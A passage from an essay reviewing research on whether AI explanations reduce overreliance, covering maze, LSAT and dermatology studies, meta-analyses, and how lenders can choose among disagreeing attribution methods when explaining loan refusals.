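The researchers also tried adapting the explanation to the model's confidence. When confidence was low, participants saw arguments for the model's two most likely answers instead of only the first. They agreed with the model's low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting a wrong answer to a four-option LSAT question helps only if the person can find the right one.

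### When an explanation makes checking easy

The most direct evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI comes from experiments with maze tasks by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022). In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching a mistake. In most earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

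Across five experiments, 731 people decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, people also saw the AI's route to that exit, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

Highlighting the route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided. Writing the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following the list was hard work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

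People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid a larger bonus per maze. If advice is right 80% of the time, checking it can raise a person's chance of a correct answer by at most 20 percentage points. Checking is therefore worth at most a fifth of a cent when the bonus is one cent, and at most 10 cents when the bonus is 50 cents.

The maze results do not contradict the clinical ones, because the two kinds of explanation contain different information. Anyone can confirm that a maze exit is right by checking that the route to it crosses no walls. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of check. It may show that the knee network relied on the tag, but the knee may be arthritic anyway. Debugging explanations are meant to show what a model used, so they will rarely make a single answer easy to verify.

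### Explanations written by language models

Language models normally give reasons with their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these reasons support the answer but don't necessarily describe how the model reached it. They are therefore closer to an argument than to a debugging explanation. The table shows how often people in three experiments answered correctly with and without these reasons.

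| Experiment | Right advice: answer only | Right advice: with reasons | Wrong advice: answer only | Wrong advice: with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% | 74.6% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 62.5% | 89.2% | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Kim and colleagues asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Adding reasons made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that drew on several kinds of data. Explanations helped people accept right advice but did not significantly change how often they corrected wrong advice. According to the paper, this does not show that people became better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly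 between the two.

In the third experiment, reasons helped with both. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people LSAT questions with advice that was right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy was 48.5% with the answer alone, 72.5% with reasons written by ChatGPT-5, and 55.5% with reasons written by people, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study. Bansal and colleagues had made their arguments for wrong options as polished as those for right ones. ChatGPT-5's arguments for wrong answers may have had flaws that readers could see, but the experiment did not test this.

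The LSAT result is encouraging, but each condition had only 20 people, and participants still failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice. The same researchers found no benefit from explanations on visual puzzles. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer. Seeing an explanation then left accuracy about the same (48.8%) but raised their confidence.

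Two results from Kim and colleagues fit the idea that people need something they can check. When answers came without reasons, adding links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. People were also more accurate on wrong answers when the reasons contradicted the answer (30.3%, compared with 16.7% when they didn't). For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

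Sources can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw a language model's answer with citations and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. This is an association, and harder questions may have both led to more convincing citations and made physicians less certain. The study also had no condition without citations, so the overall gain could have come from the model's answers alone.

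### Averages over many experiments

The results of single experiments depend heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested that others might study explanations less.

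Two years later, the same researchers studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read studies and combining results from 420 papers. The two main figures were similar to the earlier ones, at 0.53 and −0.35, but this time people gained more from AI help when the AI explained itself.

Explanations written by language models may well be more useful than older heat maps. But the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. They also report the association only for gains over people working alone. In the experiments that measured the AI's own accuracy, those gains were largest where the AI was better than the people. In those cases, people could become more accurate by accepting more of the AI's advice, even if their judgement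 didn't improve.

### People on the receiving end

A letter explaining a refusal can make an applicant feel that the decision was fair without helping her understand, contest or change it, so experiments need to measure these outcomes separately.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured understanding by asking members of the public to predict a model's output. People who could see a formula with two features predicted its output best. People who could see all eight weights of a larger formula did worse than people who saw no weights. Loan applicants could perhaps follow a lender's published formula if it had three features, but a longer one might confuse them.

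Counterfactuals may be easier to understand than attributions. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise were shown either counterfactual images, attributions from LIME, or attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation. Those who saw counterfactuals did better on measures of understanding. They also reported more satisfaction and more trust, though more trust is a benefit only if the model is reliable.

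This research often measures satisfaction and trust. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) studied both using simulated diagnoses, partly out of concern that patients might ignore or reject correct ones. But patients can also trust a diagnosis too much. If a model based its diagnosis on a hospital tag, a reassuring explanation could make the patient less likely to seek a second opinion.

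Kim and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to worry that explanations may leave more mistakes uncorrected because people ask fewer questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.8 without reasons and 5.5 with them, the same as for right answers with reasons. Showing reasons also cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. These people were checking facts, though, and someone who has just been refused a loan has a stronger motive to object.

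It is harder to study whether explanations help people change a decision. When Upadhyay and colleagues tested recourse, they calculated whether a later model would approve the altered records, which does not show how many real applicants could make the changes. A lender could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either a list of attributions or a counterfactual. It would then count how many in each group noticed errors in their records, appealed successfully or later qualified for a loan. Whether applicants felt fairly treated is a separate question, which the lender could ask in a survey.

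### When attribution methods disagree

Someone who understands an explanation may still not know that another method would have given a different one. Krishna and colleagues named such conflicts between methods the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they encountered it in their daily work.

The invented loan model shows how easily it arises. The refused applicant earns £40,000, uses 60% of her credit limit and has recently moved. The table gives three attributions for the same refusal and, for each, the two reasons that would appear in her letter.

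| Method | Income | Card use | Recent move | Two main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.5 | Recent move, income |
| Gradient × input | +2.0 | −2.4 | −0.5 | Card use, recent move |
| Shapley values, compared with the average applicant | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | Card use, income |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The first method measures how much the score would change with another £1,000 of income, another percentage point of card use or a move. Its results depend on the units, so measuring income in tens of thousands of pounds would make the gradient for income as large as the gradient for a move. The second method multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that feature, which makes her income count in her favour. The third compares her with the average applicant, which makes the same income count against her.

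These disagreements arise even with a three-term formula that anyone can read. With a neural network, explanation methods can disagree further because they also approximate the network in different ways.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. The paper treats explanations as one signal among several for debugging and checking a model. Greater agreement would make a developer's work less confusing, but it would not prove that the explanations were faithful. Ferreira and colleagues found that training can change attributions while leaving most of the network's computation unchanged.

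### Who chooses the explanation

When explanation methods disagree, it is only an inconvenience for a developer, because she can test them. If one method highlights the hospital tag and another highlights the joint, she can erase the tag, run the network again and see whether the diagnosis changes. She can repeat this on hundreds of images. She also gains nothing by believing the more flattering heat map, because any fault will still be there when the hospital uses the network.

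The applicant has one letter and cannot run the model. The lender chose the explanation method and may prefer some reasons to others. Suppose the lender would rather not defend using recent moves, which its own engineer suspects are a spurious feature. It can use Shapley values and give two reasons, so that the letter mentions only card use and income. The CFPB's commentary allows this comparison with the average applicant, so the letter could be lawful as well as accurate.

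Bordt and colleagues make the general argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They consider an organisation that wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can successfully contest. The organisation can produce such explanations even without designing its model to fool a particular method, because there is no uniquely correct explanation to compare them with. For example, a lender with five attribution methods, two comparison groups and three ways of grouping features could generate 30 lists of reasons for refusing one loan and send the applicant the most convenient list.

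This need not involve bad faith. A lender's staff might try several methods, find that some give odd-looking reasons, and settle on the one whose letters produce the fewest complaints. Each step would seem sensible to them, but they would end up favouring explanations that people don't question.

If the lender had to choose its method before seeing any cases, it couldn't pick a different one for each applicant, although it could still choose a method that generally suits it. An auditor or regulator who could run the model would provide a stronger check, because they could change the applicant's recent move in the model's input and see whether the decision changed.

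There is less room to dispute whether a counterfactual is true, because the model either approves an applicant with card use of 25% or it doesn't. But the applicant can only test this herself by repaying £3,500 and applying again.
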